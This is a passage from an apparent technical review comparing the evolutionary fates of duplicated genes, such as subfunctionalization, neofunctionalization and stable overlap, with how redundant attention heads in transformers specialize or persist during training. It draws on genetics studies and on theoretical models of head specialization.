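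Call the duplicates A and B and the third gene C. If losing C is unexpectedly harmful when A alone is missing, A does something that B cannot fully replace. If C matters more than expected only when both A and B are missing, each duplicate can cover for the other. Let $D$ be the number of harmful two-gene interactions involving either duplicate, and $T$ the number of harmful three-gene interactions involving both. The trigenic interaction fraction is then

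$$\frac{T}{D+T}$$

For the duplicates *ECM13* and *YJR115W*, $D$ is 12 and $T$ is 40, which gives 0.77 and indicates a large overlap.

The team could calculate the fraction for 161 pairs. The values formed two clusters, with 114 pairs below 0.4 and 47 above. *SKI7* and *HBS1* are in the lower cluster. Their proteins both respond when the cell's protein-making machinery stalls, but one acts on stalls at the end of an RNA message and the other on stalls in the middle. *MRS3* and *MRS4*, with a fraction of about 0.85, both encode proteins that carry iron into mitochondria.

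The remaining 79 pairs had too few interactions to classify. They tended to belong to larger gene families, so other genes in the family may have compensated even when both duplicates were missing. Standard growth conditions can also hide a gene's function. In 63 pairs one duplicate had many more interactions than the other, and in 22 of these the one with fewer interactions was more active, or was needed, in special circumstances such as starvation or spore formation.

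The results also depend on how one calculates the expected fitness of a triple mutant. Suppose that deleting any one of three genes does no harm and deleting any two reduces fitness from 1 to 0.6. Kuzmin and colleagues' formula subtracts the three pairwise losses of 0.4 from 1 and predicts a fitness of −0.2, which is impossible. A triple mutant that barely grows, with a fitness of 0.1, then looks healthier than expected. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, instead multiply the pairwise effects, which predicts a fitness of $0.6^3$, or 0.216, so the same mutant looks sicker than expected.

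Applying this formula to 7,957 three-gene interactions from Kuzmin and colleagues' work changed the sign of 12% of them. Nearly 500 new harmful interactions appeared, which were enriched for other signs of redundancy. The original analysis therefore probably understates how much the duplicates overlap.

### Why some overlap lasts

Slow decay does not easily explain an overlap that has lasted 100 million years. With the 3.5-million-year half-life from the earlier example, practically no shared subfunctions would be left. Even if they decayed ten times more slowly, only 14% would remain.

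Kuzmin and colleagues propose that the functions of many genes are *entangled*, meaning that the same part of the gene serves more than one of them. A duplicate then cannot lose a function it shares with its partner without also damaging a function that it alone performs. This extends Force and colleagues' point about overlapping regulatory elements to the protein itself. The University of Minnesota's *When two are better than one* (2020), an account of the research for general readers, gives the example of proteins embedded in cell membranes. These proteins need water-repelling segments to fit into the membrane, and a mutation that changes those segments can destroy all of the protein's functions.

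Kuzmin and colleagues explored the idea in a simulation. They gave each artificial gene several functions, each dependent on a stretch of the gene, and varied how much the stretches overlapped. They then duplicated the gene and added random mutations, each of which destroyed every function that depended on the mutated position. They discarded any pair whose copies could no longer perform all the original functions between them, and continued until neither copy could tolerate another mutation.

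The copies usually divided the functions between them when entanglement was low. When it was high, one copy was usually lost, because almost any mutation ruined most of what that copy did. At intermediate levels, many pairs divided some functions and shared others, and further mutation could not remove the overlap. Redundancy can therefore be a stable end state even without selection for a backup.

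Real yeast genes fit this picture reasonably well. In pairs with a high trigenic interaction fraction, the two proteins more often had evolutionary constraints at the same positions, as expected if neither could change freely. But this is a correlation, and the constrained positions in similar proteins might overlap for other reasons. The fraction was only weakly related to how fast the sequences had diverged.

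Long-lasting overlap also occurs in animals. *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports silencing both members of duplicate gene pairs in a nematode worm. In 11% of the pairs, silencing both genes had an effect that silencing either alone did not, and some of these overlaps had lasted for more than 80 million years.

### Surveys of surviving duplicates

Biologists compare many pairs of duplicated genes at once to find out how duplicates diverge across whole genomes. In *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used measurements of gene activity in individual brain cells from humans, mice, lizards and lampreys. They called a gene a marker for a family of cell types if it was distinctly more active in that family than in other brain cells.

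They inferred that the ancestral gene had marked a cell type, such as astrocytes, if at least one of its descendants did so in three or more of the four species. They counted a change as subfunctionalization when one copy no longer marked an ancestral cell type but its duplicate still did, and as neofunctionalization when a copy marked a cell type outside the ancestral set. Across 2,693 gene families, subfunctionalization accounted for about 78% of the changes in marker use and neofunctionalization for 21%. In less than 1% of the changes, every copy had lost an ancestral role.

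Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may detect subfunctionalization more easily than neofunctionalization. One likely reason is that a role gained soon after duplication, before the four species diverged, would appear in all four and look ancestral. Birchler's warning about differences in gene activity also applies to these figures.

Amphioxus, a small, fish-shaped animal whose lineage split off before the vertebrate genome doublings, provides an independent check. In vertebrates, *Sox9* helps produce brain cells called astrocytes, and its duplicate *Sox10* helps produce others called oligodendrocytes. Amphioxus has a single counterpart, *SoxE*, and its supporting brain cells use this gene together with others that are active in separate cell types in vertebrates. In this gene family, at least, vertebrates seem to have divided an older, broader role among the duplicates.

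In 58–76% of the two-copy families, however, one copy was generally more active than the other across cell types, with the percentage depending on the species and the type of duplication. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to selection on the total amount of protein, which could preserve both copies long enough for them to diverge. Birchler and Yang describe a related outcome called hypofunctionalization, in which both copies become less active and the organism needs both to make enough of the product.

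How a gene was duplicated may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Zhu and colleagues found about the same mixture of changes after whole-genome and small-scale duplications. *The Roles of Whole-Genome and Small-Scale Duplications in the Functional Specialization*, a study of yeast, concludes that whole-genome duplicates tend to divide ancestral functions and small-scale duplicates tend to acquire new ones. The yeast study inferred function from genetic interactions, while Zhu and colleagues used gene activity in different cells, so the two studies may have measured different things.

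The broadest survey, *Unveiling the functional fate of duplicated genes through expression profiling* (2025), covers 926,814 duplications in 143 species, from bacteria to plants and animals. The researchers estimated how much each copy's protein should have changed, given its gene family's typical rate of change and the time available. They then checked whether either copy had changed significantly more or less than expected. The two copies had evolved at similar rates in 86% of the duplications, and one had evolved faster in the other 14%.

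Where the rates differed, the slower copy usually stayed closer to the ancestral gene. The researchers compared each copy's predicted protein structure with that of a related gene from another species, chosen so that sequence difference was similar. The median similarity score was 0.77 for the slower copies and 0.72 for the faster ones. In data from 16 animals and 20 plants, the slower copy also tended to keep the older pattern of activity, while the faster copy was active in fewer tissues.

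Ohno's scenario predicts this, but a fast-changing copy may also be losing its function. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, the slower-changing copy of the gene *PRP18* has kept its old role. The faster-changing copy showed no detectable activity in young seedlings, and disabling it had no visible effect.

Duplicate genes can do different jobs even if they evolve at equal rates. Mice have two versions of the gene *Rnf113a* that have evolved at similar rates and are both active in many tissues, but one is needed for neurons to develop and the other for making sperm.

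### Survivorship bias

Surveys of living genomes mostly count the duplicate pairs that survived, a problem known as survivorship bias. A pair that lost one member long ago now looks like a single gene or is missing from the comparison. The survey of 143 species also left out duplications that were followed immediately by gene loss. A high rate of subfunctionalization among surviving pairs is therefore weak evidence of what usually happens to a new duplicate.

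The DDC model shows how large the difference can be. If 1,000 duplicated genes each have three subfunctions, and mutations destroy each regulatory element at 0.3 times the rate at which they disable the coding region, the model predicts that about 847 pairs will lose a member and the other 153 will survive by dividing their functions. Researchers who followed all 1,000 pairs from the start would correctly conclude that duplicates are usually lost, while researchers who examined only the survivors would correctly find that every pair had subfunctionalized.

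The *E. coli* experiment and the brain survey are compatible because Mihajlovic and colleagues started with intact pairs and counted how many lost a working copy, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared pairs that had already lasted for hundreds of millions of years. Survivorship bias does not explain the whole difference between the results, because even the bacteria that kept two working copies showed no specialization. The experiment was also short and left the regulatory DNA unchanged, while the survey measured differences in gene activity, which often come from changes in that DNA.

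Even a perfect record of surviving duplicates would not reveal what first preserved them. *The altered evolutionary trajectories of gene duplicates* points out that the processes that preserve a new pair may differ from those that later give the genes new functions. Two genes with different functions today might have survived at first because the cell needed the extra protein, and diverged only much later.

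Whole-genome duplications make it possible to estimate how many duplicate genes are lost. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, including the 551 surviving pairs. If we ignore genes gained or lost for other reasons, its ancestor had roughly 5,450 genes before the genome doubled. About 10% of the resulting pairs have survived, and the rest have lost one copy.

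## What the comparison assumes and what it predicts for heads

Geneticists can estimate how many duplicates yeast has lost because they know each pair began as a single gene. Attention heads have no such history, so the comparison depends on how many conditions of the gene models hold during training. In those models, two copies descend from one ancestor and start out identical. Mutations occur randomly and separately in each copy, within a population where chance and selection determine which variants spread. The gene's functions can be lost one at a time, and selection acts on what the two copies achieve together.

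Researchers have applied ideas about duplication to neural networks before. In *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, Seoane (2020) weighs benefits against drawbacks to work out when a brain should keep two versions of the same circuit. *EIGEN* (2018) duplicates blocks of a network as one step in an automated search for better designs. In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, simulated organisms could duplicate their genes, but one that needed a second copy of a logic function rewrote its code from scratch instead. No published study seems to have tested the comparison directly on attention heads, so the tests proposed below are extrapolated from genetics and are not an established method.

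### Descent and convergence

Two genes are paralogs if they descend from a duplicated gene, however similar they look today. Similarity can also arise without common descent, as with the wings of bats and insects, which biologists call convergence. Similar heads in ordinary training are a case of convergence.

The heads of a new transformer have different random weights. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) includes a proof that two random heads are expected to produce quite different attention scores. But in the trained language and image models the paper examines, most heads attend in much the same way as some head in the previous layer, so training must have produced this similarity.

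Heads from separately trained models provide stronger evidence, since they cannot share an ancestor. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* trained the same small architectures up to 50 times from different random weights and searched each layer for the closest match to a given head. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Even dissimilar heads score fairly high on this measure, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself, but the first-layer heads clearly converged.

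Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The models were nine differently initialized versions of Pythia, an open family of language models, at each of four sizes. Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, but their location varied. At the smallest size, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Training to predict text evidently favors having a head of this kind, and whichever head is best placed becomes one. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so they may still differ in what they contribute.

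Training therefore starts with *exchangeable* heads rather than identical copies. The heads differ in their weights but have the same chance of ending up in any given role. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) tracked how this symmetry disappeared in one run of a small model with eight heads per layer. The variation among a layer's heads was spread over the equivalent of about seven independent patterns at the start and about two at the end. That drop does not establish specialization, because it could mean that a few heads came to dominate or that many heads became alike.

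### Random mutation and a shared gradient

Mutations arise without regard to their effects, and a mutation in one gene copy leaves the other untouched. Gradient descent calculates every change from its effect on the training loss, and it changes all the heads in the same step. The toy model from earlier illustrates the consequence. Heads A and B add $a$ and $b$ to the logit of the correct token, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives that token. With the standard loss, $-\ln p$, the gradient is the same for both contributions:

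$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -(1-p)$$

If head A writes 5 and head B writes nothing, $1-p$ is 0.018. If both write 5, it is 0.00012. A second working head therefore reduces the pressure on the first by a factor of almost 150, much as a duplicate gene weakens purifying selection. A chance null mutation then disables one copy of the gene, but in the network the pressure eases equally on both heads and the gradient does no random damage to either. The closest equivalent to a null mutation is weight decay, which acts gradually and on every head at once.

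One might object that randomness is a superficial difference. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that looks much more like evolution. It adds a small random number to every weight, always keeps the change if the loss falls, and keeps a change that raises the loss by $\Delta L$ with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$. If the mutations have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average change in a weight per step is

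$$\langle \Delta w \rangle = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise. So blind mutation followed by selection can produce the same path as following a calculated gradient, even with a single network.

However, the proof requires small mutations, and a null mutation eliminates a gene copy's function in one step. Gradient descent cannot make such a jump because it follows the local slope of the loss, which is nearly flat around a redundant head.

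Training has its own randomness, because each step uses a different sample of text. But all the heads share this noise, and its effect can be the opposite of mutation's. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied nearly identical units in *Stochastic Collapse*. Identical units receive identical updates, so the noise in the gap between two units fades as the gap closes. Suppose each step multiplies the gap by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, yet one step of each kind leaves only 75% of the gap, and ten of each leave about 6%. Such noise can pull two units together even when the loss would be lower if they differed.

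Chen and colleagues found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical weights in two trained image-recognition networks. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports that noisier training data left more symmetry among the units of a small network. Neither result concerns attention heads, but both undermine the assumption that chance always drives copies apart, as independent mutations do to two identical genes.

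### One network instead of a population

Ordinary training changes a single network, so no variants compete or drift to fixation, and the population size $N$ in the gene formulas has no counterpart. The prediction that small populations favour subfunctionalization and large ones favour neofunctionalization therefore cannot apply to attention heads.

Some researchers train language models with populations. In evolution strategies, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes them, a program makes randomly altered versions of a model, scores each one, and moves the original's weights by a score-weighted average of the alterations. One study fine-tuned language models this way with a population of only 30. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a model from scratch with this method takes a much larger population, and notes that ordinary gradients remain the usual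 method.

Even this is not natural selection in the sense of the gene models, because the population of altered models serves to estimate a gradient. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model learned Sudoku, the altered versions performed worse than their parent for nearly all of training, while the parent steadily improved. Survival of the better offspring cannot explain that improvement.

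### Joint selection and separable functions

Heads match the gene models most closely in that the training loss depends on their combined output, so a change in one head does no harm if another compensates. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* found that the residual stream was more similar across training runs than the individual heads were. We would expect this if training constrains the combined output more tightly than the individual heads, although the comparison used a different similarity measure for each.

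Attention heads only partly meet the condition that functions be separable. A head can attend to different things in different contexts, so it could lose one behaviour and keep another. But *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) argues that a single head often combines several simpler attention units, and that one unit can be spread over several heads. About 25% of the units its method extracted were spread this way. Unlike a regulatory element, which belongs to one gene copy, a head's subfunction may belong to a group of heads, and then no pair of heads can divide it between them.

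A head that has stopped responding to some feature can also learn to respond to it again whenever gradient updates push it in that direction. In the DDC model, by contrast, a destroyed regulatory element does not return, which is why complementary damage preserves both genes.

### What would count as each fate

Hahn's distinction between outcome and mechanism also applies to heads. The fact that two heads now respond to different features is an outcome. They may have shared a job and then divided it, or they may have differed from the start of training and never overlapped. Only the first history resembles subfunctionalization.

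Birchler sets a strict standard for subfunctionalization. The ancestral functions must be divided between the copies, deleting either copy must reduce fitness, and there must be no route back to a single gene. The clearest case is a pair active in entirely different cell types, where losing either gene does harm. He lists several similar situations that don't meet the standard. One copy's activity may drift down while the other's drifts up, leaving the total unchanged. Or the pair may have undergone hypofunctionalization, in which both copies still do the same thing but deleting either one is harmful.

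Hahn gives a numerical example of this last problem. If an organism needs 100 units of an enzyme and each duplicate gene makes 50, it needs both genes even though they do the same thing. Two heads could similarly each contribute part of a logit, and ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that they do different jobs. One can test this by removing one head and doubling the other's output. If that repairs the damage, the heads were contributing to the same quantity; otherwise, they were probably doing different things.

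The ancestral function is also hard to establish. Geneticists usually infer it from a related species that has only one copy. Without that reference, Hahn explains, nobody can tell whether a function found in just one duplicate is new or was lost by its partner. Researchers who study networks can do better if they have saved checkpoints, by measuring what both heads did earlier. They could also train a model with fewer heads as a stand-in for the single-copy relative, but would then have to decide which heads correspond. Trott suggests comparing heads by function, timing during training, position, connections to other parts and the geometry of their weights, but considers only function strictly necessary.

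Showing neofunctionalization requires evidence of a loss as well as a gain. Hahn points out that if one gene acquired a new function and kept all its old ones, nothing would preserve the unchanged copy. For attention heads, this means showing that the head with a new function has lost at least part of its old one. Birchler warns that an enzyme can begin to act on a different substance with no change in where or how strongly its gene is active. Attention plots can similarly miss a change in a head's output.

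Researchers have to remove heads together to establish stable overlap, because single ablations miss the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) jointly ablated internal features, not heads, in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but a chain of features would also give ratios below 1. Recording a head's output before and after removing its partner would distinguish overlap in the intact model from backup behaviour, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats as a separate phenomenon.

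The table shows how to measure these criteria. The first row is a precondition for the rest, and the last describes the shared output that can be mistaken for subfunctionalization.

| Fate | Evidence in genes | Evidence needed in heads | Study that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier shared function | Single-copy relatives perform the functions now found in the pair | Both heads did the same job at an earlier point in training | Ablation at early checkpoints, or training that starts from copied heads |
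| Loss of one copy | One copy is a pseudogene or has disappeared | A head that once mattered no longer does, whether its partner is present or not | Single and joint ablation at successive checkpoints, then pruning |
| Subfunctionalization | Each copy lacks a different ancestral function, and deleting either does harm | Each head drops a different part of the shared job, and neither can replace the other | Ablation on separate types of input, before and after the split |
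| Neofunctionalization | One copy has a function that single-copy relatives lack, and has lost an old one | One head takes up a job that neither did before and gives up old work, which its partner continues | Checkpoints with tests for both jobs |
| Stable overlap | Deleting both genes does more harm than the single deletions predict, even in ancient pairs | Removing both heads raises the training loss by more than the two single effects combined, and this persists | Joint ablation at several late checkpoints |
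| Shared output | Both copies make the same product, but one alone makes too little | Removing either head does harm, and strengthening the other repairs it | Ablation combined with rescaling |

Birchler's requirement that the change be irreversible needs adapting, because a network can relearn almost anything with enough training. A workable version would be to remove one head, train the rest of the network for a fixed number of steps, and see whether the other head takes over what the removed head did.

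### Predictions that could fail

If heads decay for the same reason as genes, because nothing maintains an unused part, then idle heads should shrink under weight decay and persist without it. If they shrink in both cases, silencing them must have reduced the training loss. This is possible in theory, but it depends on the model. In the simplified transformer of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), surplus heads add lasting noise to the output unless the attention function suppresses them. The paper notes that in models of regression from examples in the prompt, a different task, surplus heads eventually do no harm.

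If heads divide their work as duplication-degeneration-complementation (DDC) describes, each should lose part of a shared job without getting better at the part it keeps. Gradient descent makes this unlikely, because it also improves the part a head keeps when doing so lowers the loss. A pair of heads that improves as it divides the job would look more like escape from adaptive conflict.

Gene theory also predicts that a backup lasts if the primary fails often enough. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, causes such failures, so backups should be more common in models trained with it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that as GPT-2 small was trained further on sentences like the one about Mary and John, the rest of the network became better at compensating for the removal of one important head. The paper suggests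 dropout as a partial cause but did not test this. A test would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

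## Theory: how similar heads separate during training

Gene copies diverge through separate mutations, but gradient descent adjusts all heads together, so something else must separate heads that begin alike. Theorists have looked for that cause in models with a single attention layer, where a few equations can describe all of training.

### Identical heads stay identical

Suppose heads A and B in one layer have weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. Both compute the same function $f$ of their weights and the text $x$, and the layer adds their outputs:

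$$o = f(x; w_A) + f(x; w_B)$$

The chain rule gives the two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_A} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial f(x; w_A)}{\partial w_A}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_B} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial f(x; w_B)}{\partial w_B}$$

The first factor is the same for both heads because they write to the same sum. If $w_A = w_B$, the second factor is the same too, so the heads receive the same update and their weights remain equal at every later step. A different batch of text changes both updates equally, and weight decay shrinks both heads' weights by the same fraction. Only something that treats the heads separately, such as dropout on individual heads, can make their weights differ.

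To copy a unit without changing what the network computes, the copies must split the original's output weights, or their combined output would double. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) derive the effect on the gradients in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*. If a copy takes a share $\alpha$ of the output weights, the gradient on its copied input weights is $\alpha$ times the original gradient. The copies therefore move together after an even split, but after a 90/10 split one copy's input weights move nine times as fast as the other's, so the copies diverge. Even an uneven split doesn't separate them if training has already converged, because any share of a zero gradient is zero. This is one reason copied units can fail to diverge in practice. The theorem concerns ordinary feedforward units, but the chain rule gives the same result for a head with a copied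 $W_{QK}$ and a divided $W_{OV}$.

As long as the copies' input weights match, moving output weight from one to the other doesn't change the network's function, so the loss is the same for every split. Without weight decay, the split could drift, as the relative activity of some duplicate genes does. Weight decay pushes the split towards equal halves because its penalty depends on the squares of the weights. For example, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, while an equal split gives $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$.

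### When a small difference grows

Ordinary heads start with different random weights, but this difference alone doesn't push them further apart. In the earlier toy model, the contributions of heads A and B have the same gradient, however far apart they are. If they start 0.01 apart, gradient descent alone keeps them 0.01 apart, and adding weight decay slowly closes the gap.

For the gap to grow, the loss has to fall when the heads move apart. Let $d$ be the difference between the heads along some direction in their weights. Close to the symmetric state, where $d = 0$, the loss is approximately

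$$L \approx L_{\text{sym}} - \tfrac{1}{2} C d^2$$

There is no term proportional to $d$, because swapping the heads reverses the sign of $d$ and leaves the loss unchanged. In suitable units of time, gradient descent then gives

$$d(t) = d(0)\,e^{Ct}$$

If $C$ is negative, the gap closes and the heads merge. If $C$ is positive, the symmetric state is unstable: a gap of exactly zero stays at zero, but any other gap grows exponentially. This growth is what physicists call symmetry breaking. The time it takes to reach a visible size $\delta$ is

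$$t = \frac{1}{C}\ln\frac{\delta}{d(0)}$$

With $C = 1$, a gap of 0.01 grows to 1 in 4.6 units of time. A gap of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, takes only twice as long, 9.2 units. The heads look the same for most of that time and then separate quickly. The shape of the loss determines whether they separate, and if they do, the random initial weights determine which way each head goes.

### Finding a marked token

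Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová analysed a model of this kind in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. The input is a sequence of $L$ tokens, each a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a hidden mark, and the model has to return that token. The mark is a weighted sum of $F$ fixed directions, or features, $k^*_1, \dots, k^*_F$, whose weights can vary between sequences.

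Each head has a single trainable vector $k_h$. The head scores each token by the dot product of $k_h$ with the token's vector, converts the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the token vectors. The model's output is the unweighted average of the outputs of all $H$ heads. There is no $W_{OV}$, so heads can specialize only in what they attend to.

Two sets of overlaps describe the state of the model:

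$$m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k^*_f, \qquad q_{hh'} = k_h \cdot k_{h'}$$

The first measures how strongly head $h$ responds to feature $f$, and the second measures how closely the vectors of two heads align. When $D$ is very large, the loss depends on the heads' weights only through these few numbers, and a small set of equations predicts how these numbers change. Simulations with $D = 10{,}000$ closely match the predictions.

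In the main example, the mark has two features: one that is the same in every sequence and one whose sign flips at random. All heads benefit from aligning with the constant feature. The flipping feature creates a conflict, because a head aligned with it gives the marked token more attention when the sign is positive and less when it is negative.

A simplified calculation shows why separation helps. It uses two heads and ten tokens, and leaves out the constant feature and the random scores of the nine unmarked tokens. An aligned head gives the marked token a score of $+2$ or $-2$, depending on the sign, and a score of $s$ produces an attention weight of $e^s/(e^s + 9)$. The error is $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is the average of the two heads' weights on the marked token.

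| Arrangement | $w$ when the sign is positive | $w$ when the sign is negative | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads ignore the feature | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Both heads align with it | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| One aligns with it, one with its opposite | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The last two arrangements give the marked token the same average attention, 0.23. The specialized pair does better because it gives that much in every sequence, and under squared error, large errors increase the loss more than small errors reduce it.

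Training starts with all overlaps near zero. The gradient towards the constant feature is nonzero and the same for every head, so all the heads align with that feature within about one unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For the flipping feature, the gradient contributions from sequences with positive and negative signs cancel out, so the heads start near an unstable equilibrium and move away from it exponentially, as in the calculation above.

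The size of $D$ matters because a random vector in $D$ dimensions has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{D}$ with any given direction. The time this overlap takes to grow to a visible size is proportional to $\ln\sqrt{D}$, so specialization time grows as $\log D$. At $D = 10{,}000$, the initial overlap is about 0.01 and the heads separate after about 10 units of time. At $D = 1{,}000{,}000$, separation should take about 50% longer under the same law. Sagitova and colleagues prove the logarithmic law for small starting weights and a weak average signal, and their simulations also agree with it outside those limits. They conjecture that the transition becomes perfectly sharp as $D$ grows.

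The two heads end up with equal overlaps with the constant feature and opposite overlaps with the flipping one. Both still do the job they shared at the start, and each now also does part of a second job that a single head could do only badly.

When there are several features of unequal strength, the heads learn the strongest first, because the gap between heads grows at a rate proportional to how much the feature varies. In a run with three features and eight heads, the heads came to cover the eight possible combinations of signs, so each head responded to every feature rather than just one. If the random starting weights send too many heads one way along a feature, some later switch to the other side and even out the split.

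### What surplus heads cost

The attention weights of an ordinary softmax head add up to one, so the head always returns something. When the mark doesn't match what the head is tuned to detect, the head returns a mixture of irrelevant tokens, and this noise enters the average at full strength.

Take two heads with opposite vectors and a very strong mark. One head puts all its attention on the marked token, and the other spreads its attention evenly over the nine unmarked ones. The output is half signal and half noise. On the model's own error measure, which adds up the squared errors in the weights of all ten tokens, that comes to

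$$0.5^2 + 9 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.28$$

Perfect attention would score 0, and equal attention to all ten tokens would score 0.90. Making the mark stronger does not help. Sagitova and colleagues prove that whenever the whole mark can appear with either sign, the error stays above a positive lower bound for any choice of head vectors. Learning a fixed output weight for each head does not remove this bound, because the head that adds noise in one sequence is the one needed in another.

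The remedy is a head that can switch itself off for a particular input. One modified softmax adds a learned term to the denominator:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'}}}$$

If no score is large enough relative to $b$, all the weights are close to zero, and so is the head's output. With this change and a scale factor to compensate for the heads with near-zero output, the error can approach zero as the mark gets stronger.

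Surplus heads may still be removable. When Sagitova and colleagues pruned heads one by one in the same model and rescaled the remaining output, they could remove roughly $H - F$ heads without serious loss, for instance four of eight when there were four features. Removing more than that did the most damage in models whose heads could switch off, which suggests that those heads had specialized more.

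Surplus heads have a different fate in other models. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer layer that learns regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt lists inputs and outputs of an unknown linear rule, and the model must predict the output for a new input. The rule consists of several independent tasks, and there are at least as many heads as tasks. For each task, a head has an attention strength $\omega$, which sets how sharply it picks out similar examples, and an output strength $\mu$, which sets how much it adds to the answer.

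All heads begin with the same $\omega$ and slightly different values of $\mu$. Early in training, the head with the largest $\mu$ for a task (marked with a star) pulls away from any other head:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\mu^\star}{\mu} \approx \lambda d_i\,(\omega^\star - \omega), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\omega^\star}{\omega} \approx \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_e}}\,(\mu^\star - \mu)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the task's signal, $d_i$ the number of input dimensions the task uses and $d_e$ the head's internal width. A head that leads in output strength comes to lead in attention strength, which widens its lead in output strength. The starting weights therefore determine which head takes over each task. After a slow warm-up, the loss drops suddenly, and each task ends up being handled almost entirely by one head.

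For a head that lost, $\omega$ hardly changes and $\mu$ falls to zero. The head still attends but writes nothing, so it adds no noise. Surplus heads are therefore harmless here, but they are harmful in the marked-token model, where every head has a fixed share of the output. The equations contain no weight decay; the surplus heads' output falls to zero because it raises the loss. A pseudogene also loses its function, but this happens because its mutations spread without selection acting on them.

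Surplus heads need not fall silent even in regression. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, started from ordinary random weights and found that several heads shared a single task. They formed two groups, one attending more to examples similar to the new input and the other attending more to dissimilar ones. When the attention scores are small, a head of the first kind returns approximately $\bar{y} + \epsilon g$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average output of the examples, $\epsilon$ is small and $g$ carries the information about the rule. A head of the second kind returns $\bar{y} - \epsilon g$. The trained model subtracts one from the other:

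$$(\bar{y} + \epsilon g) - (\bar{y} - \epsilon g) = 2\epsilon g$$

The unwanted average $\bar{y}$ cancels, which a single head cannot achieve. With more than two heads, their output strengths still add up to about zero. He and colleagues cite an earlier finding that heads beyond two do not improve performance, so a model with eight has six more than it needs. But removing any one of the eight would upset the cancellation and bring back part of $\bar{y}$. A head can therefore be surplus, in that a smaller model would have learned the task equally well, without being redundant in the trained model. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, individual heads handled several tasks at once.

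Heads can also end up dividing the work without ever having overlapped. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a simplified regression model without the softmax, in which all heads start with tiny weights and are inactive. They become active one at a time, and the loss drops each time. Each new head learns the direction of greatest input variation that no active head has yet captured.

### How much data separation requires

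Training longer usually also means seeing more text, so either could cause a late separation. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, isolate the effect of data. They use the marked-token task with a fixed set of $N$ sequences and ask which weights minimize the training error plus a penalty on large weights. They vary $\alpha = N/D$, the number of sequences per dimension.

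With enough regularization, two heads given the constant and flipping features have identical overlaps when $\alpha$ is below a critical value. Above that value, their overlaps with the flipping feature have opposite signs. These overlaps grow continuously from zero, but the error curve bends sharply at the threshold, so this is a phase transition in the physics sense. Below the threshold, more training would not separate the heads, because keeping them identical gives the best available fit.

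A short calculation, valid for strong regularization and a mark whose features average to zero, shows where the threshold comes from. Near the unspecialized state, an overlap of size $m$ changes the training objective by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty and $C$ measures how much the error falls as the heads separate. The penalty holds the heads at zero and the data push them away from it. The data win when $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$. The same $C$ sets the pace of training on an unlimited supply of fresh sequences, where separation takes a time of about $(1/C)\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)$, with $\eta$ for the size of the starting weights. A feature with twice the $C$ needs half the data and half the time. The correspondence is exact only in the limit of strong regularization and tiny starting weights.

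When features differ in strength, each has its own threshold. In one example with four heads and features of strength 5 and 4, the heads separated along the stronger feature first and along the weaker one only with more data. Catteau and colleagues call this cascade a statistical form of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before subtle ones. Here the bias arises from the amount of evidence in the data, regardless of the path training takes.

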